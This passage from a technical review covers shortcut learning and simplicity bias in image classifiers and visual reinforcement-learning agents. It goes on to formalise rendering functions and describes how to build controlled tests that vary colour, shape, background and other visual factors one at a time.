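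Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns to combine information from them. They trained each network ten times from different starting weights. In all three kinds of network, the answers matched the colour almost 100% of the time. In the fully connected network and the transformer, they matched each of the other cues in about a third of the pictures, the rate expected by chance from a network that uses only colour. ResNet-20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead.

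They explain this order by complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Earlier theoretical work argues that if one picks a network's weights at random, the probability p(f) of getting a function *f* falls exponentially with its complexity K(f):

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants *a* and *b* do not depend on *f*. If this is right, many more of the weight settings that fit the training pictures use colour than use orientation, and training will probably end at one that uses colour.

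Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by finding the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. They also estimated the size of each cue's basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training leads to that cue. To do this, they trained networks to use the cue, shifted the weights by varying amounts and retrained the networks on the ambiguous pictures. If the networks still used the cue after larger shifts, that indicated a larger basin.

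| Cue | Weights needed to learn it | Order of preference | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | About 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | About 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | About 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The complexity estimates match the order in which networks prefer the cues, but the order based on the basins has size and shape swapped. Networks that had learned colour still used it after large shifts in their weights, while networks that had learned another cue gradually switched to colour. Colour solutions also lay in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights had little effect on the error.

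The estimates depend on the network's design, however. A convolutional network can detect colour with a filter one pixel wide, so colour takes very few weights. Orientation might take fewer weights in a network with a different design. The order also comes from tests on simple shapes against a black background, so it may not hold for a maze agent choosing between colour and shape. On photographs of faces, Scimeca and colleagues found a milder preference for ethnicity over gender and age. None of these three features fully explained the networks' answers, so the networks were probably also using some unlabelled cue.

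### A shortcut one pixel wide

The size of a circle affects its availability, but a very small feature can also be highly available. Wu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. For each category, they searched 8,192 combinations of position and colour for the one that differed most, and most consistently, from the original pixels. They then set the pixel at that position to that colour in all of the category's training images.

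ResNet-18 normally classifies 94% of the unaltered test images correctly, but after training on the altered images it classified only 15.6% correctly. Guessing would give 10%. Five other networks, including two transformers, scored between 11% and 22%. Versions of one architecture with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights all scored between 15% and 22%, with no clear trend by size.

A network trained on normal photographs classified 99.5% of the altered images correctly, so the images still contained what was needed to recognise the objects. To check what the network trained on altered images had learned, Wu and colleagues moved the altered pixels onto different images. This network's answer matched the pixel's category 72% of the time, while the normally trained network's answers matched at chance.

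They also varied how the pixel was chosen:

| Change to the training images | Accuracy of ResNet-18 on unaltered test images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.0% |
| Best position and colour for each category | 15.6% |
| Random position and colour, fixed for each category | 50.7% on average |
| Best position for each category, random colours | 46.2% |
| Fixed colour for each category, varying positions | 85.3% |

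The pixel's position was therefore more useful to the network than its colour. This is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. One possible reason is that photographs contain pixels close to the chosen colours, which would make colour alone less reliable.

Some changes to training weakened the shortcut. Cutout, which blanks out a random part of each training image, raised the accuracy to 62%, and combining it with a wider set of random image changes raised it to 80%. Standard adversarial training, which adds small worst-case changes across the whole image, left it at 11%. The method has to interfere with the particular cue. Blanking out part of an image can hide a single-pixel cue, but slight changes to every pixel may leave it visible.

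### Measuring availability in ordinary images

Hermann and colleagues could set the availability of a feature because they generated the data themselves. In ordinary photographs, researchers have to measure availability, and they have no agreed way to do so. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is hard to define uniquely. Other work has called a feature simple if a linear classifier can read it from the network before training, or if a short program can describe it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that even "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images.

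Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, define features as eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along each one shrinks in proportion to

e^(−ηλt),

where λ is its eigenvalue, η the learning rate and *t* the training time. If one feature has ten times the eigenvalue of another, then by the time its error has fallen to 1%, the other's is still at about 63%. This fits a pattern that *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes, in which networks learn simple functions first and move on to more complex ones only as far as the data require.

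Learning a feature first does not by itself explain why a network still relies on it when training ends. Lim and colleagues offer one reason, which applies even to linear networks. Suppose a shortcut works for most of the training data, and the examples form clusters whose centres point in unrelated directions. For a cluster that holds a share π of the data and whose centre lies at distance *m* from zero, the weight on its direction after training has the size

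πm / (v + πm²),

where *v* is the average variance within the clusters. With m = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. If *v* is only 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, and the difference nearly disappears. This is why Lim and colleagues object to the assumption of tight clusters, which hides the effect.

The result qualifies the claim that linear networks are unbiased, but does not refute it. The weights in the formula are the best a linear rule can have for that data. Hermann and colleagues measure bias relative to an optimal classifier that is itself linear, so they would probably count this reliance as justified by the data. A designer who wants the robot to ignore the background would still object to the reliance.

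For real images, Lim and colleagues measure availability by how well a labelling of the images aligns with the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. When they put a small patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits, the patch's availability rose with its size. On Waterbirds and a dataset of faces, the labels the network had learned had higher availability than the correct ones. The evidence from Waterbirds is weak, however. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the difference was 0.015 and the spread over five runs was 0.045. With squared error, the difference was 0.018 and the spread was 0.008. Lim and colleagues also chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so these labels were bound to describe its behaviour well.

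The measure can also fail when there are several shortcuts. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. At first the network classified every bird as a land bird, because 78% of the training images showed land birds, and only later did it learn to use the background. Measured during training, the background's availability was lower than that of the correct labels, yet the network's final answers followed the background more closely. Lim and colleagues suspect that the network relied on the background because it predicted the correct label in 95% of the training images. An agent could similarly start by repeating whichever action is most often right and then learn a visual cue, in which case availability would not identify the cue.

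### Data, architecture or training method

A network's preference for a cue could come from the data, the architecture or gradient descent. The clearest evidence about the data comes from experiments that keep the architecture the same. When Hermann and colleagues enlarged the circle or removed patches of background, the same architecture relied on different features, so the way a feature appears in an image affects whether the network relies on it.

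Other experiments keep the data the same and change the network. In those by Hermann and colleagues, depth and nonlinearity increased the bias. Architecture seems to affect the strength of the preference more than its order, as colour ranked first in all three networks that Scimeca and colleagues tested. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) also reports very similar behaviour across architectures, optimisers and activation functions. When all features were perfectly predictive, performance stayed perfect after the complex ones were scrambled but fell to about chance when the simplest was scrambled.

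The starting weights can matter more than both. In one experiment by Lim and colleagues, 95% of the cats in the training images were dark and 95% of the dogs were bright. A ResNet-18 that started from random weights relied on colour. One already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animals themselves. This resembles the cart whose weights start at (1, 0). But previous training does not always keep a network from learning a shortcut. Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on normal CIFAR-10 images and trained it further on the images with altered pixels, and it switched to relying on the altered pixels. The cart would not have switched, because it had no error left to correct. In a real network, the loss rarely reaches exactly zero, so training can continue to change the weights even when every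 answer is right.

The role of gradient descent is harder to isolate. Wu and colleagues found that networks trained on the altered images had moved less far from their starting weights when they first reached 90% training accuracy, which fits the idea that training finds a nearby solution. But Scimeca and colleagues' explanation would account for the same result without gradient descent, since simple solutions would be common throughout the space of possible weights. Their measurements can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, because they used gradient-based training to find which solution each set of weights would lead to. A better test would be to draw weights at random, keep only those that fit the training data and count how many use each cue. If the preference for colour were just as strong, gradient descent would not be needed to explain it.

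According to *SimBa* (2024), researchers first attributed networks' preference for simple functions mainly to gradient descent, but later work suggests that it also comes from the architecture itself. *SimBa* strengthens this preference in reinforcement-learning agents because simpler functions often generalise better. The preference can therefore help an agent on new levels of the same game, but harm it when a simple cue stops working.

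The loss function is another possible cause. Training with cross-entropy pushes a network to increase its margin, the distance between its outputs and the point where its answer would change. Some researchers consider this the main reason for shortcuts. Lim and colleagues tested this by penalising large outputs and by training with squared error, which does not push the margin up indefinitely. The networks relied on shortcuts both times, so the margin cannot be the only cause.

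Together, these experiments support the view that availability depends jointly on the data and the network. A red pixel is easy to use because of how it appears in the image and because the network has a simple way to read it. The separate contribution of gradient descent can be calculated exactly for the cart, but it is uncertain in large networks.

### Texture and shape

The best-known such preference is for texture. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified objects mainly by texture, whereas people mostly use shape. Hermann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin might lead a network to mistake it for an elephant. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), Jo and Bengio found around 2018 that filtering some spatial frequencies out of the training images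 made test performance much worse, which suggested that the networks depended on surface statistics.

Many of the texture experiments used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, so the network had to follow one or the other. Such a test shows which cue the network favors, but not how much it relies on each, and the result depends on how the experimenter makes the images. In one later study that Hermann and colleagues describe, the texture covered the whole image, including the background. As the experimenters faded it out of the background, the networks increasingly classified by shape. At least part of the preference for texture therefore came from how much of the image it filled.

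Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, rather than forcing a choice between cues, and measured how much this affected networks and people. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part of an object, and newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. The early results therefore do not prove that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. But local shape can still be a low-level cue, because a network can detect a short stretch of outline without recognising the object it belongs to.

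Burgert and colleagues also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A ranking of cues based on ordinary photographs may therefore not hold for game screens or robot cameras.

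## The rendering function: separating the state from its appearance

When an agent's score drops after an experimenter repaints the walls of a maze, the experimenter can attribute the drop to the new colour only if nothing else changed, such as where the walls are or what earns a reward. Researchers can ensure this by treating the game as one fixed problem that the simulator can draw in many ways.

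### One problem, many pictures

Cherepanov and colleagues write the problem as

M_ξ = (S, A, P, r, Ω, O_ξ, ρ₀, γ).

Here *S* is the set of latent states and *A* the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and r(s, a) is the reward. Ω is the set of possible images, ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and γ is the discount factor. The observation kernel, O_ξ(o | s), is the probability that state *s* produces image *o*, where ξ stands for all the visual settings, such as background colour and brightness. If a state always produces the same image under given settings, the kernel reduces to a rendering function, o = φ_ξ(s).

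At each step, the simulator draws an image of the current state, the policy chooses an action based on the image, and the simulator calculates the reward and the next state from the current state and the action. Only the drawing depends on ξ, so changing only the appearance means changing O_ξ and keeping everything else in the problem the same. An experimenter can check this by recording the actions from one episode and replaying them under other visual settings, with the same random numbers for the game's chance events. The states and rewards should match at every step, because the simulator does not use the image to calculate them.

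The task determines what counts as appearance. In the maze, the goal's colour belongs to the rendering because it does not affect the reward. If a robot has to pick up the green cup, the colour of each cup helps determine the reward, so it belongs to the latent state.

Other papers use the same idea under different names. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) considers families of environments that share latent states and dynamics but each have their own "emission function". *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) uses the term "rendering function". In its example of a robot, the state consists of the positions and velocities of the robot's moving parts, and the observation is a stack of frames from a particular camera angle. A stack is useful because a single frame does not show velocity.

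### Features that stay the same and features that change

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the observation into two parts. In the notation above, their rendering function is

φ_ξ(s) = h(f(s), g_ξ(s)).

The function *f* is the same in every level and might draw the character, monsters and items. The function g_ξ differs between levels and might draw the background and textures. The function *h* combines their outputs into one observation.

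Both parts depend on the state, so an agent can sometimes choose the right action within a single level from g_ξ alone. If the clouds move backwards as the character advances, their position shows how far the character has got. In a new level with different clouds, a rule based on their position may produce the wrong action. Song and colleagues developed the scheme after finding that agents in a Sonic the Hedgehog game relied on the on-screen timer, which also tracks progress. The irrelevant cue in *When Listening Becomes Easier* is similar, except that it correlates with the instruction.

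Observational overfitting occurs when an agent overfits to properties of the observation that are irrelevant to the underlying dynamics. Song and colleagues measure it by the generalization gap. For an agent that trains on *m* levels with settings ξ₁ to ξ_m, the gap is

(1/m) · Σᵢ J(π; M_ξᵢ) − E_ξ[J(π; M_ξ)],

where *J* is the expected return. The first term is the average over the training levels, and the second is the average over all levels that the generator could produce. Since the levels differ only in g_ξ, a policy that ignores g_ξ has the same expected return in all of them, and its gap is zero. The converse does not hold, because a policy that fails everywhere also has a gap of about zero. This is one reason why Cherepanov and colleagues report success rates and distances as well as returns.

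Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt this scheme but object to treating each level as a separate decision problem. They argue that the agent faces one problem, because the dynamics and the reward are the same in every level, and that only the distribution of observations matters. For a purely visual change, both descriptions give the same average score. Their description distinguishes observational overfitting more clearly from failure when the dynamics or the reward change, which they consider a much harder problem.

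### Why gradient descent keeps the irrelevant part

Song and colleagues first tested the scheme on the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state is a list of numbers, each next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost is a sum of squares that the policy should keep low. The best action is a linear function of the state. Instead of the state itself, the policy receives a longer list,

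o = (W_c s, W_ξ s),

in which the matrix W_c is the same in every level and W_ξ is random for each level. Neither matrix loses information, so the policy could recover the state from either part. By default, *f* supplies 100 numbers and g_ξ supplies 1,000.

If the policy trains on a single level, infinitely many solutions are optimal, because it can take a share α of the correct action from *f* and the remaining 1 − α from g_ξ, for any α. These policies all act identically in that level, but only the one with α = 1, which ignores g_ξ, is optimal across all levels.

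To find out which solution gradient descent reaches, Song and colleagues analysed a one-step version. The action is added to the state, s₁ = s₀ + a₀, and the cost is half the squared length of s₁. The ideal action is therefore −s₀, which brings the state to zero. As with the cart and its gauge, the weights on both parts grow together until the error in the training levels is zero. Further training then leaves the weights on g_ξ in place.

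The split depends on the number of training levels. If the weights start at zero and the irrelevant parts of the *m* levels point in unrelated directions, the final policy takes m/(m + 1) of its action in each training level from *f* and 1/(m + 1) from g_ξ. With one level, the shares are equal, and with nine levels they are 90% and 10%. The share of *f* grows because the same weights on *f* help in every level, while each level needs its own weights on g_ξ.

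In a new level, the contribution from g_ξ is mostly missing, and the action falls short. A policy that trained on one level moves the state only about halfway to zero, which leaves about a quarter of the cost of doing nothing. Song and colleagues' formula for the expected cost in a new level simplifies to

n/(2(m + 1)²) · (1 + nm/p),

where *n* is the number of state variables and *p* the number of irrelevant inputs. Doing nothing costs n/2. With 10 state variables, 1,000 irrelevant inputs and 10 training levels, the policy's cost is 0.045, compared with 5 for doing nothing.

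Random starting weights can do far more damage. Training never changes the weights in directions that no training observation covers, so whatever was there at the start remains. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of ψ, they add

(ψ²n²/2) · [(m + 2)/(m + 1) − m²n/((m + 1)p)]

to the expected cost. For the same example with ψ = 1, this comes to 50, or ten times the cost of doing nothing. With ψ = 0.01 it is only 0.005. More levels also help: with 100 levels, the most that the theorem covers here, the extra cost at ψ = 1 falls to about 1.

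The full problem has many steps, and its objective is no longer a simple bowl-shaped function of the weights. Song and colleagues have no exact formula for this case, but they measured the gap and found that it grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs, so a hundred times as many would make it about ten times as large. The one-step formulas don't include this growth. Song and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds worse solutions because the objective is more complicated, but they do not prove it.

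The square root probably doesn't apply to images, where a thousand background pixels may all have the same colour. The linear problem is also easier to fix, because the irrelevant numbers always occupy the same places in the list and a penalty on the first layer's weights can largely suppress them. On a game screen, however, a cloud and a monster can occupy the same pixels at different times.

### Larger networks and the irrelevant part

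Song and colleagues then added more linear layers to the policy, or made its layers wider. A stack of linear layers can represent only the functions that a single linear layer can, yet the generalization gap shrank and the policy's overall weights became smaller. The extra layers must therefore have changed which policy gradient descent found. Theoretical bounds that researchers use to predict the gap in image classification had little predictive power here.

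The results depended more on the task with nonlinear networks. Agents trained on ten levels of simulated control problems, where *f* supplied 30 numbers and g_ξ supplied 100. Adding tanh layers helped agents balance a pole on a cart, and wider ReLU layers helped a simulated swimmer. In some other tasks, training did little to improve performance on new levels.

To test convolutional networks, Song and colleagues rendered the state as an artificial 84-by-84-pixel image, half from *f* and half from g_ξ. They compared three networks with about 600,000, 622,000 and 823,000 weights. The largest did best on new levels and the smallest did worst, the same order as on CoinRun. They then removed the half from *f*, so the networks could succeed only by memorising each level. When the underlying problem was linear, the smallest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, the middle one could memorise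 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorise 2.

This is good evidence that a larger network does not necessarily memorise more, but it does not isolate the effect of size, because all three networks differ in design and the first two differ by only 22,000 weights. Song and colleagues also trained much larger image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers all earned the maximum score of 10 in training, but scored about 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new levels. AlexNet scored 3.0 on new levels and Inception-ResNet-v2 scored 6.5. CoinRun's levels also differ in layout, so some of these drops may have nothing to do with appearance.

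The results seem to conflict with those of Hermann and colleagues, who found that deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. One possible reason is that their shortcut feature worked the same way throughout the training data, while g_ξ changes from level to level. A policy can use one rule for *f* in all ten levels but needs several for g_ξ. If larger networks are more biased towards simple rules, they could favour the shortcut in Hermann and colleagues' experiment and *f* in this one. This is a conjecture, but it suggests that the conclusion "larger networks rely less on irrelevant features" is too general.

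### From a policy on images to a policy on states

The agent chooses actions from images, but the experimenter wants to know how it behaves in a given state. Cherepanov and colleagues connect the two by averaging the policy over all the images that the state can produce:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s).

The policy π_ξ is called the induced state policy. Suppose the character stands at the edge of a pit and a visual setting adds random noise to the image. In 60% of the images, the pit is clear enough that the agent always jumps, and in the other 40% it jumps half the time. Its chance of jumping in this state is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Anyone who recorded only states and actions would find that the agent jumps at this pit 80% of the time.

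Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the pixel policy π, under the visual settings ξ, produces every sequence of states and actions with the same probability as π_ξ acting directly on the states. The starting states have the same distribution for both policies. In each state, both policies choose each action with the same probability, by the definition of π_ξ. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so its distribution is also the same. Repeating this argument at each step extends the result to the whole episode.

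Both policies therefore have the same expected return, J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M), where *M* is the underlying problem without any images. For two visual settings ξ and ξ′,

J(π; M_ξ) − J(π; M_ξ′) = J(π_ξ; M) − J(π_ξ′; M).

Any loss from a visual change is exactly the difference in performance between two state policies in the same problem. If the settings differ only in brightness, the change in brightness caused the loss. This holds for any measure that depends only on states and actions, such as distance travelled or whether the agent finished.

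The theorem doesn't explain why brightness affected the agent. The policy may have used brightness as a cue, or its filters may respond less strongly to the edge of a pit in a brighter image. An experimenter still needs a crossed test to distinguish a shortcut from this kind of fragility.

### How a small change in behaviour affects success

Suppose a level has three pits that the character can clear only by jumping, and a missed jump ends the attempt. The agent always jumps at the training brightness, but a change in brightness lowers its chance of jumping at each pit to 0.8.

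| | Training brightness | New brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jumping at a pit | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of clearing at least one pit | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of clearing at least two | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chance of clearing all three | 1 | 0.512 |
| Expected number of pits cleared | 3 | 1.952 |

The expected number of pits cleared is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95. Success falls by 49%, while the number of pits cleared falls by 35%. In a level with ten such pits, the same agent would succeed 11% of the time and clear about 3.6 pits on average. The success rate therefore depends on how many places in the level the agent can fail, as well as on how much the visual change affects it.

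A strict definition of success can widen the difference. In Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game, an ideal run covers a distance of about 500 in 500 steps, and success requires 490. An agent that hesitates for slightly more than ten steps can fail despite covering nearly 98% of the distance. This probably helps explain why many of their visual changes reduced success far more than distance.

### When the image or the policy has a history

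The three-pit calculation assumes that the simulator produces a new image at each pit, independently of the earlier ones. Suppose it instead decides at the start of an episode whether all the images will be clear or noisy. In 60% of episodes the agent clears every pit, and in 40% it has a one-in-two chance at each. Its overall success rate is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.65,

not 0.512, even though its average chance of jumping at the first pit is still 0.8. The expected number of pits cleared is 2.15 instead of 1.952.

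The platform game can choose a background at random for each episode and keep it throughout. The theorem still works if the experimenter applies it to each background separately and then averages the scores, but averaging the policies first gives the wrong answer.

A policy with memory can cause the same problem even if the simulator draws each image independently. An agent might judge from its first image whether the level is noisy, then be more or less willing to jump for the rest of the episode. Its chance of jumping at a given pit would then depend on what it had seen earlier, so no single probability would describe it. Cherepanov and colleagues avoid this by training agents without memory on one frame at a time. For other agents, one can count the memory as part of the state. Any loss must still come from the visual change, but the simple state policy no longer describes the agent.

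### When the physics changes too

The configuration file for the platform game also sets gravity, friction and jump force. Cherepanov and colleagues keep these the same within each pair of training and test conditions. If an experimenter lowered the gravity along with the brightness, the best moment to jump might change, and a lower score could no longer be attributed to vision alone.

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a test of generalization should allow a single policy to be optimal under every training and test condition. Changing the texture behind a game meets this requirement, because the right action stays the same. A hidden change in gravity may not meet it, because many simulated robots receive only the positions and velocities of their joints, and a single reading of these does not reveal the gravity.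 If low and high gravity call for different actions for the same reading, a policy without memory cannot be optimal for both. Training on a mixture of the two can still find the policy with the best average score, but that policy is a compromise between them.

Giving the policy the missing information can restore the requirement. Irpan and Song mention adding gravity to the policy's input, or letting it infer gravity from earlier states and actions. In one experiment they describe, a robot policy with a recurrent network, which has a memory, learned to encode the physics settings in its internal state. So memory complicates the theorem about images, but it may be what an agent needs when the physics varies.

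### When the image no longer shows what the task needs

The theorem holds even if the screen is always blank. The policy would then choose actions with the same probabilities in every state, and the loss would still be a difference between two state policies. But it would be unreasonable to blame the agent for not using information the screen didn't show.

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) rules this out by requiring each observation to uniquely determine the state that produced it, so that a perfect decoding function from observations to states exists. This is stricter than most tasks require, since a policy only needs the facts that affect which action is right.

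To see what happens when the condition fails, add three low ceilings with spikes to the level with three pits. The agent has to jump at each pit and must not jump under the spikes. A new visual setting draws the pits, the spikes and everything around them in white, so that all six places look identical. A policy without memory must jump with the same probability *q* at each, and its chance of finishing is

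q³(1 − q)³.

This is highest at q = ½, where it equals 1/64, or about 1.6%. An agent that used the pits and spikes exactly as the designer intended would drop from 100% to 1.6% at best, and no other memoryless policy could do better. An experimenter who looked only at the scores might conclude that the agent had learned a shortcut.

The condition also has to hold across all the visual settings together. Suppose the ground is brown and the pits are black in training, and a new setting swaps the colours. Under either setting alone, an image shows where the pits are. But if the ground and pits can have the same shapes, the same image could show one level under the first setting and, under the second, a level with the ground and pits exchanged. No policy without memory can act correctly in both levels unless something else in the image identifies the setting. As *Generalization Through the Lens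 of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out, generalizing to a new emission function can be impossible unless it shares some structure with the earlier ones. In the scheme of Song and colleagues, *f* provides that structure.

Real visual changes are often less clear-cut because they can also hide information about the state. Adding 50 to channel values of 150 and 190 keeps them distinct, but adding 120 turns both into the maximum, 255. Cherepanov and colleagues train agents on the platform game without the brightness filter, then test them with it set to 1, the top of its range from −1 to 1. We can't tell from the drop in success how much is due to missing contrast and how much to the way the policy uses the image. In another of their tests, seven moving objects have the same shape and colour as the agent's character, so a single frame may not show which one the agent controls.

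An experimenter can check whether the new visual setting hides information the task needs by training a second agent with that setting from the start. If the second agent performs well, the image contains enough information for the task, and the first agent's drop in performance comes from what it learned. If the second agent also fails, the cause remains uncertain, because the information may be in the image but too hard for that network to learn to use.

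## Building tests in which each visual factor is set separately

To find out whether a policy uses colour or shape, an experimenter must set the two separately. Suppose a designer wants a mouse at a junction to reach a reward by going left when a sign on the wall shows a line and right when it shows a gem. In training, every line is red and every gem is green, so going left for red and right for green works just as well.

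### From a list of factors to a grid

The experimenter first lists the latent factors, which here include the sign's shape, colour and position, the texture of the walls, the mouse's appearance and the brightness, and then notes which of them affect the reward or the next state. Of these, only the sign's shape does, so it belongs to the latent state and the others to the rendering function.

The next step is to decide how the simulator draws each setting. Any two settings of a factor have to look different. Scimeca and colleagues used a collection of shapes in 40 orientations, but a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn. They gave orientations that looked identical a single label. Otherwise, even a network that recognised orientation perfectly would have got some squares wrong.

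Two colours and two shapes make four kinds of sign:

| Sign | Where it appears | Exit with the reward (shape rule) | Exit that the colour rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Training and test | Left | Left |
| Green gem | Training and test | Right | Right |
| Red gem | Test only | Right | Left |
| Green line | Test only | Left | Right |

Scimeca and colleagues call the training combinations the diagonal because they lie along the diagonal of a grid with colours as rows and shapes as columns. With more factors, the diagonal becomes a small part of the grid. Their four cues with three categories each make 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and only three appear in training.

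Experimenters score a network's answers over the whole grid of cue combinations, once for each cue. A mouse that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 50% for shape, because colour and shape indicate the same exit in half of the cells. With *L* categories, the score for the unused cue is 1/*L*.

These averages can hide differences between policies. A mouse that goes left only for the red line, and right for every other sign, scores 75% for both cues. So does a mouse that always chooses correctly for the training signs and at random for the crossed ones. The results for each cell distinguish them, because the first mouse always goes right in the crossed cells, while the second goes right half the time.

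Factors outside the question should vary at random in both training and the test. If the walls were always grey in training and brick in the test, a mouse that hesitated at the junction might be reacting to the bricks. A good crossed test combines familiar parts of the image in a new way, without adding any new parts. The experimenter can also use the same held-out levels for all four signs, so that the layout, starting square and chance events are the same for each.

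### Making the objects equally visible

A difference in size can act as an extra cue, as it could for the network that sorted stars from moons. The objects have to match in size in the small image the agent receives, because shrinking a picture can affect some objects more than others. In the original maze, shrinking the image hid the line in about half of the levels but the gem in only about a fifth, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects and kept every maze at five by five squares.

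Experimenters also need to check contrast. Pure red and pure green have equal channel values in a colour image, but the usual conversion to grey gives green a brightness of 150 and red only 76. A red sign would also contrast less with a reddish wall than a green sign would. A program can check for such differences across a few hundred levels by counting the pixels of each sign that remain in the agent's image and measuring how much they differ from their surroundings.

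If the test shows two objects at once, the agent must be able to reach either one without running over the other, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the dead ends from their mazes. Reaching either object ends the episode, but each gives a different reward, so a program can count the choices. The simplified maze also cut the time for one training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes.

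### Controls and repeated runs

An agent may fail because the task itself is hard. To check for this, an experimenter can train another policy on the latent state instead of pixels. In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) recorded both states and images for simulated walking and navigation tasks, with a million steps in each dataset. They treat the score of a policy that learns from states as a realistic upper bound for policies that learn from images, and call the difference between the two scores the representation gap. A large gap means that the agent has trouble recovering the state from the image, but it doesn't show which visual factor is responsible.

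Ortiz and colleagues also recorded the navigation tasks with the goal, a green sphere, left out of the image. They did this to study training without a visible goal, but hiding the goal can also serve as a control. If a policy still went straight to hidden spheres placed at random, it would have to be getting their positions from something else in the image.

Testing an agent that receives no useful image shows how much of a score depends on vision. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) did this by turning the camera backwards in simulated control tasks. One method, QT-Opt with random cropping, averaged 820 points without visual distractions and 103 with a moderate level of changing distractions. Methods in the latter setting barely did better than the agent with the backwards camera, so the 103 points are little evidence of remaining skill.

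A test that counts which object an agent reaches also needs to allow for objects reached by accident. The maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore includes an invisible object, which an agent can step on only by chance. At the junction, the equivalent control is a blank sign. If the mouse goes left in 80% of episodes with a blank sign, it has a general preference for the left exit, and the experimenter should account for that preference before attributing left turns to a red gem.

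Finally, the experimenter repeats the whole procedure with different random seeds. If 7 of 10 trained agents follow colour, a 95% confidence interval for the share among all possible training runs is about 40% to 89%. If 70 of 100 do, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%. Running more test episodes for the same ten agents would measure each one more precisely but hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between agents.

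### What older test environments mix together

Most older environments were not designed to isolate single visual factors. Cobbe and colleagues explain that Procgen's level generator determines the layout, the choice of pictures, and where and when characters and objects appear. Researchers usually train agents on the first 200 levels of each game and test them on the full range, according to *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If an agent scores lower on new levels, the cause may be an unfamiliar background, an unfamiliar layout or both.

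A change of scene can also alter the task. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) train agents in one fixed scene and test them under five kinds of change: appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure and the robot's body. To test scene structure, they move a simulated car from highways to narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts, and add hard rain at sunset. All the learning methods did badly, but the result doesn't show whether the roads or the weather was responsible. In another test, they replace the robot arm with a different model and use a controller that keeps the meaning of the commands the same, but the new arm still differs physically.

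Several visual factors may change together even when the task stays the same. The walking tasks of Ortiz and colleagues come in three versions. The first has no distractions, the second has a picture as background, a random camera position and a random colour for the agent, and the third has a video background and a moving camera. If an agent does worse in the second version than in the first, any of the three changes could be the reason.

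The Distracting Control Suite comes closer to setting each factor separately. Stone and colleagues keep the physics of six tasks the same and vary the camera, colours and background, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The best methods, trained without distractions, lost half their score at a camera setting of 0.2 or a colour setting of 0.6. They lost as much when a new background made up less than a tenth of a blend with the original. These scales can't be compared directly, because a camera setting of 0.2 allows angles of up to 18 degrees and distances of 0.9 to 1.3 times the original, and no common unit relates this to a change in colour. In four of the six tasks, the background setting also changes the floor, which Stone and colleagues made partly or completely transparent so that the new background would be visible.

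Testing factors separately does not replace testing them together. In one experiment, Stone and colleagues trained agents with mild distractions that stayed the same throughout each episode. A version of QT-Opt kept 91% of its normal score with camera changes, 95% with colour changes and 59% with new backgrounds. If these effects were independent, an agent facing all three would keep

0.91 × 0.95 × 0.59 = 51%

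of its score. It kept only 37%.

| Environment | What stays the same | What may change together |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | The rules of each game | Layout, pictures, and the place and timing of objects |
| RL-ViGen | The general kind of task | Roads and weather in one test, a robot's appearance and body in another |
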